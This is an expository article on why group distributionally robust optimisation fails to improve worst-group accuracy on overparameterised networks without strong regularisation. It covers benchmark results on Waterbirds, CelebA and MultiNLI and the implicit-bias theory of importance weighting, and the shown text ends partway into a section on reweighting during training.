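# Why group distributionally robust optimisation fails on overparameterised networks without strong regularisation

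## What does group DRO minimise, and how is it trained?

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a method of training machine-learning models when some kinds of example are much rarer in the data than others. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error, whereas group DRO minimises the error on whichever of several predefined groups has the highest error, so good results on common cases cannot make up for bad results on rare ones. On neural networks large enough to fit every training example, group DRO with the usual settings often does little better on new data than ordinary training. To do better, it tends to need strong regularisation, meaning constraints that keep the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

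A standard example is classifying photographs of birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can classify most of the training images correctly from the background alone. The background is called a spurious attribute because it matches the label in most training examples without determining it. The bird is called the core feature because it determines the label.

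*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduces Waterbirds, a dataset built around this problem and divided into four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background. Slides of the same title by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues give the errors of a network after ordinary training: 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. The average error is only 3% because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a 40% error on that group adds less than half a percentage point to the average.

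### From the average to the worst group

Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction is. That number is the loss, written ℓ(θ; x, y) for a model with parameters θ, an input x and its correct label y. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over all n training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

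If we sort the examples into m groups and write L₁, …, Lₘ for the average loss in each, the ERM objective becomes p₁L₁ + … + pₘLₘ, where pᵢ is group i's share of the data. In Waterbirds the shares are roughly 0.73 for landbirds on land, 0.22 for waterbirds on water, 0.04 for landbirds on water and 0.01 for waterbirds on land. Minimising this sum makes sense if future photographs will come in the same proportions.

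Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) drops that assumption. The researcher specifies a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet in use, and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

minimise over θ: the maximum, over all Q in 𝒬, of the expected loss when (x, y) comes from Q

Machine-learning papers usually call 𝒬 the uncertainty set, while the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls it the ambiguity set. The formula is appealing because the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the test loss if the true test distribution lies in 𝒬, as *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) points out. This guarantee therefore depends on which distributions 𝒬 contains.

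In group DRO, 𝒬 consists of every possible mixture of the m groups. A mixture is a list of weights q₁, …, qₘ, none of them negative, that add up to one. Together these lists form a shape that mathematicians call the probability simplex: a line segment for two groups, a triangle for three. Each corner stands for a test set drawn entirely from one group. The expected loss under a mixture is

q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₘLₘ

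and a weighted average can never exceed its largest entry. Putting all the weight on the worst group attains that largest entry, so the worst mixture is always a single group (or one of several, if groups tie). This is a small case of a general fact, that a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner. With two groups whose losses are 0.2 and 1.2, a mixture that puts weight q on the second has loss 0.2 + q, which is greatest at q = 1. The search over infinitely many mixtures shrinks to a comparison of m numbers, and the group DRO objective is

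minimise over θ: max{L₁(θ), …, Lₘ(θ)}

This expression does not depend on group sizes, so an average over 56 images counts as much as an average over 3,498. Importance weighting multiplies each group's loss by a fixed number chosen beforehand, whereas here the group that determines the value can change as the model changes. Training requires knowing which group each example belongs to, but the finished model receives only the photograph.

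### Why groups, and not every nearby distribution

Defining groups takes work, which can be avoided by letting the uncertainty set contain every distribution within some distance of the training distribution, as measured by a divergence such as Kullback–Leibler. This "ball" of distributions covers shifts that nobody anticipated, but it also includes many distributions that no model will ever face, and the worst case tends to be one of those.

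Oren and colleagues encountered this problem when training language models on a mixture of news and restaurant reviews. If the uncertainty set allows all the weight to fall on any one sentence, the worst case is a single data point. Requiring the worst case to cover a minimum fraction of the corpus only partly helps, because that fraction can still consist of the strangest sentences. In a toy corpus of six sentences, a model trained this way gave an ungrammatical sentence as much probability as the valid ones. Oren and colleagues therefore let only the proportions of topics vary and kept the distribution of sentences within each topic fixed. They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews. Ordinary training on a corpus of 10% reviews and 90% newswire gave 43, and the topic-based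 method reduced that by 5.5 points.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, of two classifiers, the one with the lower worst-case error rate over a divergence ball also has the lower ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case rate is below 100%. Every mistake counts equally towards the error rate, so the worst distribution in the ball moves probability from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and the resulting error rate depends only on the ordinary one. Minimising the worst-case error rate therefore leads to the same classifier as minimising the ordinary error rate.

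Hu and colleagues proposed that the user sort examples into groups, whose members gain or lose weight together. They tested this with linear models on eight datasets, grouping the examples by class and limiting how far the group weights could move. On seven of the eight, the grouped method had a lower worst-case error over those reweightings than ordinary training. On the Adult dataset, the worst-case error was 30.4% for both ordinary training and the ungrouped robust method, and 19.1% for the grouped method, but the average error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. Sagawa and colleagues remove the limit on how far the weights can move, which allows distributions outside a small ball, but these distributions can still differ only in the weights of a few groups.

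Label noise is another reason to distrust the ball. An example may have a high loss because someone mislabelled it, and a method that can reweight individual examples will give such examples more weight. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, call the worst case over joint shifts in inputs and labels "frequently too conservative". Their method does not need named groups. It lets the distribution of inputs shift while the relation between input and label stays fixed, and it guards against poor performance on any subpopulation above a chosen size. This is useful where group labels do not exist or the law restricts their collection. Duchi and colleagues give the example of lenders in the United States, who mostly may not ask loan applicants about race.

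Defining the worst case over groups makes it more realistic, but someone has to know in advance which attribute is spurious and record it for every training example. The labels can be somewhat wrong, though. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in a strongly regularised experiment on hair colour in photographs of faces, where gender was the spurious attribute. They replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, giving 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above the 37.8% from ordinary training.

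Using the maximum group loss causes a problem even when the labels are good. If one group is intrinsically harder than the rest, its loss stays highest even after the model has learned all it can about that group, and the objective still depends only on that group. Oren and colleagues saw this with long news stories, and subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the best loss attainable on that topic. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead averages the losses of the k worst groups, so that a single outlier cannot dominate.

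### The online algorithm

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reduces group DRO to a loop: compute the loss of every group, find the largest, update the parameters using only that group's examples, and repeat. Following this loop literally is awkward for a large network, because computing every group's loss exactly takes a pass through the whole dataset for each update, and estimates from a handful of examples are noisy enough that the apparent worst group may keep changing. Oren and colleagues used an online method that ranked topics by their past losses and gave extra weight to those at the top. Sagawa and colleagues found this method unstable in some settings, so they replaced the selection of top-ranked groups with group weights that shift gradually towards the groups with high losses.

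Training treats the objective as a game in which the parameters θ are updated to lower the weighted loss q₁L₁ + … + qₘLₘ and the weights q are updated to raise it. It starts from an initial network and, typically, equal weights of 1/m.

1. Draw one of the m groups at random, each with the same probability. Waterbirds on land come up as often as landbirds on land.
2. Draw a training example from that group and compute its loss under the current parameters.
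3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size for the weights.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
5. Take a gradient step on the example, that is, change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers its loss. Scale the step by the group's new weight.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of gradient ascent. The derivative of the weighted loss with respect to a group's weight is that group's loss, so the algorithm uses the loss to set how much to increase the weight. It multiplies the weight by an exponential, rather than adding to it as ordinary gradient ascent would, to keep every weight positive.

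In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use mini-batches, which are small random batches of examples, and add momentum to the parameter updates. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition in many languages, describes a mini-batch version that updates the weights of all groups present in a batch at once, using each group's average loss in that batch. For example, if two groups each have weight 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size is 0.1, the first weight becomes 0.5 × exp(0.02) ≈ 0.510 and the second 0.5 × exp(0.12) ≈ 0.564. Dividing both by their sum, about 1.074, gives 0.475 and 0.525. The parameter update then uses the gradient of 0.475 times the first group's loss plus 0.525 times the second's.

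The small changes from each update compound. If the two losses stayed fixed, the second weight would reach about 0.73 after ten updates and 0.99 after fifty, close to the corner of the simplex where the exact maximum lies. The speed depends on the difference between the losses, here 1.0, and not on their absolute size. When one group is drawn at a time, the weights fluctuate more. In this example, a draw from the easy group raises its weight to 0.505, while a draw from the hard group raises its weight to 0.530. Over many draws, the hard group ends up with most of the weight.

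Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO's running time is within 5% of ordinary stochastic gradient descent's for the same number of passes through the data. Both methods spend nearly all their time computing the loss and its gradient.

### What the convergence bound covers

Sagawa and colleagues also proved that the algorithm approaches the best attainable worst-group loss, under conditions. Let ε be the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over all T rounds, minus the lowest worst-group loss that any allowed parameters achieve. Then the expected value of ε is at most

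2m · √(10(D²G² + B² log m) / T)

where D bounds the size of the parameter vector, G the size of the loss's gradient and B the loss itself. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

Later work reduced the dependence on m, the number of groups. Drawing groups uniformly and then scaling the gradient makes the steps vary widely. In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) instead draw each group with probability equal to its current weight. With a suitable update for the weights, this reduces the factor m in the bound to √m, and they proved that no algorithm can improve on the resulting rate by more than a constant factor. Zhang and colleagues likewise reduced the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by a factor of m. These gains are modest in the usual experiments,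 which have only four or six groups.

A bigger limitation is that the proof requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, meaning that on a straight line between any two settings of θ, the loss never rises above the line joining its two end values. Linear models with standard losses meet this condition, but deep networks do not. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that most guarantees for DRO are still limited to convex problems. Their own result covers a single neuron, with an error within a constant factor of the best possible. For deep networks, the evidence for the algorithm is empirical. Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the distributions from which the algorithm draws its examples. If the algorithm draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, the theorem bounds the worst-group loss on that set but not on new data.

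### The three standard datasets

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on two image datasets and one text dataset. Researchers still use all three, for example in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). In each dataset, every combination of a label and a spurious attribute forms a group. The table gives the training counts, taken from *Mind the GAP* (2024) for the image datasets and from the *Whitening* paper for the text dataset.

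| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% |
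| | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% |
| | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% |
| | Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% |
| | Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% |
| | Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasting them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind has the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the test set has 642 images of waterbirds on land. However, when they report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their proportions in the training set.

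Researchers use a balanced validation set to choose settings such as the strength of regularisation, but real projects may not have one. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning for the worst group would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to classify whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. The test set is not rebalanced and has only 180 blond men. Misclassifying one more of them lowers the group's accuracy by over half a percentage point, so small differences between methods on CelebA mean little.

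Sagawa and colleagues' split of the MultiNLI dataset has 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the contradicting sentences often negated something, and about three-quarters of the training pairs with "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence are contradictions. A model can use these words to predict contradiction without comparing the two sentences, but it will then tend to fail on the 1,521 entailments that contain a negation.

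### Fitting the training data and generalising from it

The measure of success on these datasets is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group's test examples. The generalisation gap is test loss minus training loss, and it can be small for the data as a whole but large for one group. The group DRO objective includes only each group's training loss, so it leaves out the gap.

A network is overparameterised if it has enough capacity to fit every training example, so that its training loss can approach zero. Sagawa and colleagues used the image network ResNet50 and the language model BERT, both of which are overparameterised on these datasets. Once such a network fits every example, every group's training loss is near zero, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce in the largest group loss.

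Two common forms of regularisation can keep a network from fitting all its training data. An l2 penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the training loss, which discourages large parameters. The usual λ for ResNet50, 0.0001, is too small to prevent the network from fitting every example. A strong penalty is one with λ large enough to prevent this. Early stopping keeps the same objective but ends training after fewer passes through the data, before the network has fitted every example.

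## What happens when group DRO is applied to a large network with default settings?

If a network has zero loss on every training example, its average loss is zero over the whole training set and within each group, so the largest group loss is also zero. Losses cannot be negative, so the network is optimal for both ERM and group DRO.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, approaches zero without reaching it. The argument still works, because the average limits the maximum. Group i contributes pᵢLᵢ to the average and the other groups' contributions cannot be negative, so

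Lᵢ ≤ (average loss) / pᵢ

The worst group's training loss is therefore at most about 86 times the average in Waterbirds, 117 times in CelebA and 136 times in MultiNLI. In Waterbirds, if the average loss is 0.1, the worst group's loss could be as high as about 8.6, but if the average is 0.00001, the worst group's loss is below 0.001. An ERM network that trains for long enough therefore scores almost perfectly on the group DRO objective, even though its training does not use the groups.

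The two objectives can favour different models when no model fits every example. Suppose a model must output the same number c for every example, but the right answer is 0 for one group, with 90% of the examples, and 1 for the other, with 10%. With squared error, ERM picks c = 0.1, which gives group losses of 0.01 and 0.81. Group DRO picks c = 0.5, which gives 0.25 for both. If the model can output a different number for each group, both methods pick 0 and 1, and every loss is zero.

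Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, proved a more general version of this. In their game, a learner picks a model and an adversary picks weights for the data, for instance one weight for each gender or age range. Suppose some model has the lowest loss under every weighting the adversary can pick. Then the model that minimises the unweighted loss does too, provided that equal weighting is not at the edge of the adversary's range. This is because the difference in loss between the two models is linear in the weights, never negative, and zero at equal weights. A linear function that reaches its minimum inside the adversary's range is constant there, so the difference is zero for every weighting.

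Wen and colleagues concluded that reweighting is unnecessary in such cases. This is reassuring when the losses are expected losses over the whole population, as in the theorem. The same algebra holds for losses on a finite training set, but then it doesn't guarantee anything about performance on new data.

### What the objective leaves out

Write δᵢ for group i's generalisation gap. By definition,

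test loss of group i = Lᵢ + δᵢ

so the worst-group test loss is the maximum of Lᵢ + δᵢ over the groups. Group DRO minimises the maximum of Lᵢ alone. Once every Lᵢ is close to zero, the worst-group test loss is roughly the largest δᵢ, which does not appear in the objective.

For example, suppose two networks both have zero training loss. The first has generalisation gaps of 0.05 on a large group and 1.2 on a small one, and the second has gaps of 0.1 and 0.3. The second is much better for the small group, but the ERM and group DRO objectives are zero for both networks, so neither objective favours it. Sagawa and colleagues say in their slides that group DRO "only controls training error".

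The gap between training and test error can be small on average even when it is large for one group. The Waterbirds network that misclassified 40% of waterbirds on land at test time made essentially no training errors, so its gap was 40 points for that group but only about 3 points on average.

### The 2019 experiment

Sagawa and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training standard networks until they fitted the data. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they used a pretrained ResNet50 with an l2 coefficient of 0.0001 and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. They trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. For MultiNLI, they trained BERT for 20 epochs with no l2 penalty but with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They tuned the learning rate for ERM and used the same one for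 group DRO.

These settings are ordinary for image networks, which researchers often train to convergence, but less so for BERT, whose developers suggest about three epochs. Sagawa and colleagues checked that the longer training did not harm BERT's average test accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | Average, training | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
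| Waterbirds | ERM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| | Group DRO | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | ERM | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| | Group DRO | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 99.9% | 99.9% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| | Group DRO | 99.3% | 99.0% | 82.0% | 66.4% |

All six networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group, so the default regularisation did not stop them from fitting the data. At test time, they did far worse on their worst group. Group DRO made no difference on CelebA, where both methods correctly classified 74 of the 180 blond men in the test set (41.1%). On MultiNLI, it improved worst-group accuracy by 0.7 points. Sagawa and colleagues give a sampling error of 1.6 points for a similar BERT model, so this gain could easily be due to chance.

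Unlike the image datasets, MultiNLI has a large generalisation gap even on average. BERT's average test accuracy is 17 points below its training accuracy, and the gap for the worst group is about twice as large.

### The gain on Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO models do no better than ERM models once the training loss vanishes. This fairly describes the results on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points. Later work has repeated the general claim without the Waterbirds exception. For example, *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) cites Sagawa and colleagues as showing that DRO "performs no better than empirical risk minimization" in overparameterised models.

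The gain is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both networks, the 17-point gain corresponds to about 108 of 642 images. The sampling error of the difference is about 2.5 points, less than a sixth of the gain.

However, sampling error does not include variation between training runs, and the comparison gives only one figure for each setting. The smallest group has 56 images, so a different random seed might change the result by several points. The ERM figure looks typical, since *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also reports 60% for ERM on the Waterbirds minority. If either result was unusual by chance, it was probably the group DRO result.

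*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) gives a rough idea of how much runs vary. With both methods tuned for worst-group accuracy, ERM reached 79.7% ± 3.7 on CelebA and group DRO reached 86.9% ± 1.1. A 17-point fluctuation would be extreme compared with those spreads, although untuned runs with a much smaller group may vary more.

*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) comes closer to a replication, because it continued training on Waterbirds after the network had fitted the data. Group DRO with a loss function that accounts for group sizes reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%. Group DRO with ordinary cross-entropy scored lower, which is consistent with the 76.9% from 2019 but does not confirm it. Other comparisons do not help because they do not use the default settings. For example, *Data Debiasing with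 Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) ran group DRO on Waterbirds with an l2-type penalty of 0.1 and early stopping.

Another possible explanation is the path of training, though this is an inference that none of these experiments tests directly. The zero-loss argument shows that ERM and group DRO have the same optimal networks, but not that they reach the same one, which depends on how training proceeds. At the start, the losses are far from zero and the two methods behave very differently. Over 300 epochs, ERM uses each photograph of a waterbird on land 300 times. If group DRO draws the four groups equally often, it uses each of these photographs about 6,400 times, and gives them extra weight when their loss is high. Under group DRO, a network might learn more about the birds themselves during this phase and keep some of that after the losses have vanished.

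The group weights have much less influence later in training. With a step size of 0.1 and two groups whose losses have fallen to 0.001 and 0.003, a thousand updates move equal weights only to about 0.45 and 0.55. The gradients are also tiny by then. It should therefore matter whether group DRO starts before or after the network has fitted the data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied it afterwards, to a classifier that already relied on a spurious attribute, to compare it with other correction methods. This misses the early phase, when the group weights have the most effect. But early losses can be high merely because the network has learned little so far, so *STaR-DRO* (2026), which presents a related method for fine-tuning, recommends waiting until the second epoch or later.

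There is some evidence that the path training takes can change worst-group accuracy with little effect on the average. *Rank2Replace* (2026) trained group DRO at three learning rates without weight decay, a form of l2 regularisation. Worst-group accuracy varied by 4.9 points and average accuracy by 0.5. The worst-group variation is much smaller than 17 points.

Another possibility is that the Waterbirds training ended too soon. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) interpret the 2019 results to mean that robust methods fall to ERM's level after enough epochs without regularisation. On that interpretation, 300 epochs were too few for Waterbirds, yet 50 were enough for CelebA at a tenth of the learning rate. The two datasets also differ in task, and CelebA's smallest group is 25 times larger, so comparing them does not identify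 the cause.

Whatever caused the gain, it did not close the generalisation gap. The group DRO network made no training errors on Waterbirds, but it misclassified 23% of the worst group's test images, compared with 2.6% on average. The zero-loss argument explains why the objective could not reduce that 23% any further. It does not imply the stronger claim that group DRO never beats ERM on a network that has fitted its data, and the Waterbirds result counts against that claim.

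### Why earlier work did not find the problem

Researchers had studied DRO for years before 2019, but mostly with models that could not fit all their training data. A linear classifier with a modest number of features usually makes some training errors, so ERM and DRO result in different trade-offs. Its training and test errors also tend to be similar, even on the worst group, as Sagawa and colleagues note in their slides. Lowering the worst group's training loss then lowers its test loss too.

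Sagawa and colleagues discuss two earlier uses of neural networks that avoided the problem for other reasons. Oren and colleagues trained language models to predict text. Because the same opening words can continue in many ways, some loss remains, and improving the predictions for one topic can worsen them for another. Sinha and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers, but their uncertainty set allowed the inputs to change, so fitting the original examples was not enough to bring the worst-case loss to zero.

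Wen and colleagues had already set out the theory in 2014, but they asked whether a model class was too simple for the data. The problem with large networks is different, because they can fit every training example and still fail on new examples from a rare group.

### How the result of Hu and colleagues differs

Hu and colleagues also concluded that robust training can lead to the same classifier as ordinary training, but under different conditions. Their theorem depends on measuring success by error rate and on an uncertainty set that allows the weight of each example to change separately. It does not require zero training loss or a large network.

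Hu and colleagues extended their analysis to smooth losses such as cross-entropy, which training minimises in practice instead of the error rate. The worst-case distribution gives more weight to examples with higher losses, which has the same effect as ordinary training (ERM) with a steeper loss that penalises large losses more heavily. They proved that any stationary point of the robust objective (a point where its gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making its error rate robust to a shift in the data.

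Their experiments used linear models with an l2 penalty chosen by cross-validation. On the Satimage dataset, the ungrouped robust method did worse than ERM, even on a measure of robustness. Its ordinary error rate was 30.8%, compared with 25.2% for ERM, and its worst-case error rate over changes in class proportions was 47.9%, compared with 39.5%.

Hu and colleagues' theorems do not hold for grouped weights, so group DRO avoids the problem they identified, but it can still fail on a network that has fitted all its training data. Regularisation, even a strong l2 penalty, does not remove the problem with ungrouped weights, because the theorem about error rates holds for any two classifiers, however they were trained.

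## Why do group weights stop mattering once the training data are fitted?

Every network that fits the training data perfectly is optimal for both ERM and group DRO, so the outcome depends on the training procedure's implicit bias, meaning which of these networks it tends to pick. In most experiments, giving some examples more weight changes the early stages of training but has little effect on the final network, and for some models it provably has none.

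### Cats and dogs

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The training set had 5,000 images of each class. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained for 1,000 epochs with nine random seeds per weighting. They measured the share of test images that each network classified as dogs, which should rise with the weight on dogs if the weights matter.

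Early in training, the weighting affected the share of images that the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relation between the two, either on the cat and dog images or on photographs from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. Byrd and Lipton also took a majority vote of the nine networks trained with different random seeds for each weighting. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of individual networks that had the same weighting but different seeds. Majority votes are steadier than single networks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the weighting mattered little more than the random seed.

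This result may be unsurprising when the labels are correct, because a photograph of a cat is a cat however much weight dogs have. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment with 5% of the training labels flipped, so that an image that looks like a cat has a 5% chance of being labelled "dog". If dogs have 256 times the weight, the expected weighted loss for answering "cat" is 0.05 × 256 = 12.8, compared with 0.95 for answering "dog", so calling every image a dog minimises the expected loss. The networks instead fitted the flipped labels individually, and the weights again had little effect.

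The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. In all the experiments, the shares began to converge long after the networks had fitted the training data, and they converged more slowly when the weights were more extreme. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. With extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 epochs to stabilise, far longer than people usually fine-tune BERT.

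An l2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton suggest this is because an l2 penalty discourages large parameters and dropout does not, an explanation that fits the theory below.

One exception was a residual network with batch normalisation, in which the weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs. The effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the batch normalisation, but they could not explain why. The ResNet50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained also uses batch normalisation, which might have contributed to group DRO's 17-point gain on Waterbirds. But batch normalisation cannot be enough to produce a gain by itself, because the same kind of network gained nothing on CelebA.

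Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cats-and-dogs experiment on a smaller scale, with seven weightings between 128:1 and 1:128, three seeds and 500 epochs. By about epoch 230, the networks classified half the test images as dogs under every weighting. As before, an l2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect and dropout did not. These results held only when the training data were balanced. When Vo discarded images from one class, until the other was up to 16 times larger, the networks favoured the larger class, and weights chosen to compensate did not correct this, even with the l2 penalty. This matters for group DRO because it is intended for imbalanced data. However, Vo tried only one penalty strength, so a stronger one might have worked.

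Weights can still affect the order in which a network learns. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the two large classes by step 40, the large classes from the small ones by step 150, and the two small classes from each other at step 183. With weights, it learned all of these distinctions by about step 70. In a simplified model with squared error, they showed that weights change how quickly the model learns each distinction but not its final outputs on the training data.

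### The max-margin classifier

The theory begins with linear classifiers. A linear classifier gives an input x the score θ·x, which is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a parameter. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. If we write the label y as +1 or −1, then y(θ·x) is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is

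log(1 + exp(−y(θ·x)))

The data are linearly separable if some θ classifies every training example correctly. Doubling that θ doubles every y(θ·x) and lowers every loss, so no finite θ minimises the total. Gradient descent therefore increases the length of θ without bound. The predictions depend only on the direction of θ, so the final classifier depends on the direction θ converges to.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier, which solves

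maximise over θ of length 1: the minimum, over all i, of yᵢ(θ·xᵢ)

When θ has length 1, yᵢ(θ·xᵢ) is the distance from example i to the decision boundary. The max-margin classifier is therefore the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

The idea of the proof is that distant examples stop contributing to the gradient. Once the predictions are correct, each example contributes roughly in proportion to exp(−yᵢ(θ·xᵢ)). Suppose two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. When θ has length 10, the nearer one contributes exp(−10)/exp(−20) ≈ 22,000 times as much as the other. When θ has length 100, it contributes about 10⁴³ times as much. Eventually almost the whole gradient comes from the nearest examples, called support vectors. Since θ is the sum of its updates, its direction becomes a combination of the support vectors with positive coefficients,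 a property that characterises the max-margin classifier.

The limit does not depend on where training starts or on the step size, provided the step size is small enough. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) contrasts this with losses that have a finite minimum, such as squared error, where the starting point affects the result.

The limit does not depend on the weights either. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a short argument for whole-number weights. An example with a weight of 3 adds the same amount to the loss as three unweighted copies. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies to the dataset with the copies, and copying an example does not change its distance from any boundary, so the max-margin classifier is the same. Multiplying fractional weights by a common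 denominator makes them whole numbers and has the same effect as changing the step size.

A weight of zero is different because it removes the example, and removing a support vector can move the boundary. This may be why discarding images of one class changed the predictions of Byrd and Lipton's networks, but reducing that class's weight did not.

The argument depends on the loss shrinking exponentially as y(θ·x) grows, and Wang and colleagues show that weights keep their effect under losses that shrink more slowly. With an exponential loss, multiplying by a weight w is the same as subtracting log w from y(θ·x):

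w · exp(−y(θ·x)) = exp(−(y(θ·x) − log w))

A weight of 256 subtracts about 5.5. This matters a great deal when y(θ·x) is 5 and very little when it is 500.

A dataset with one negative example at x = −1 and one positive example at x = +1 shows how slowly this happens. The score is ax + b, so the boundary is at x = −b/a. The positive example has a weight of 256, and gradient descent on the exponential loss starts from a = b = 0, in the limit of very small steps. In the exact solution, b levels off at half of log 256, about 2.8, while a keeps growing, so the boundary approaches the max-margin boundary at x = 0. It is at −0.70 at time 1, at −0.27 at time 1,000 and at −0.16 at time 1,000,000, where the weight still visibly displaces it.

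Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a general version for linear classifiers with any fixed weights between 1/M and M. After t steps, the distance between the direction of θ and the max-margin direction is at most a constant times

(log n + D + M) / (γ log t)

Here n is the number of examples and γ is the largest achievable margin. D is a divergence measuring how far the weights are from an ideal set concentrated on the support vectors. The weights affect only the numerator, so they can speed up or slow convergence but cannot prevent it. Putting more weight on examples near the boundary reduces D and may speed up training.

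If the data are not separable, the weights keep their effect. Xu and colleagues showed that θ then has a component that stays finite and depends on the weights. In Vo's experiments on two interlocking crescents of points, logistic regression could not separate the crescents with a straight line, and its boundary still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. A small neural network could separate them, and its final boundary did not depend on the weights. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose weights when retraining only a network's last layer, in the case where the model has too few parameters to fit all the training data.

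### Weights that change during training

The results so far are for fixed weights, but group DRO changes its weights at every step. The distinction matters because Sagawa and colleagues showed that, when the loss is not convex, there may be no fixed weights whose minimiser does well on the worst group. Zhai and colleagues therefore analysed a broader class of methods, which they call generalised reweighting. At each step t, such a method gives example i a weight qᵢ(t), with the weights adding up to one, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss

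q₁(t) · ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + qₙ(t) · ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)

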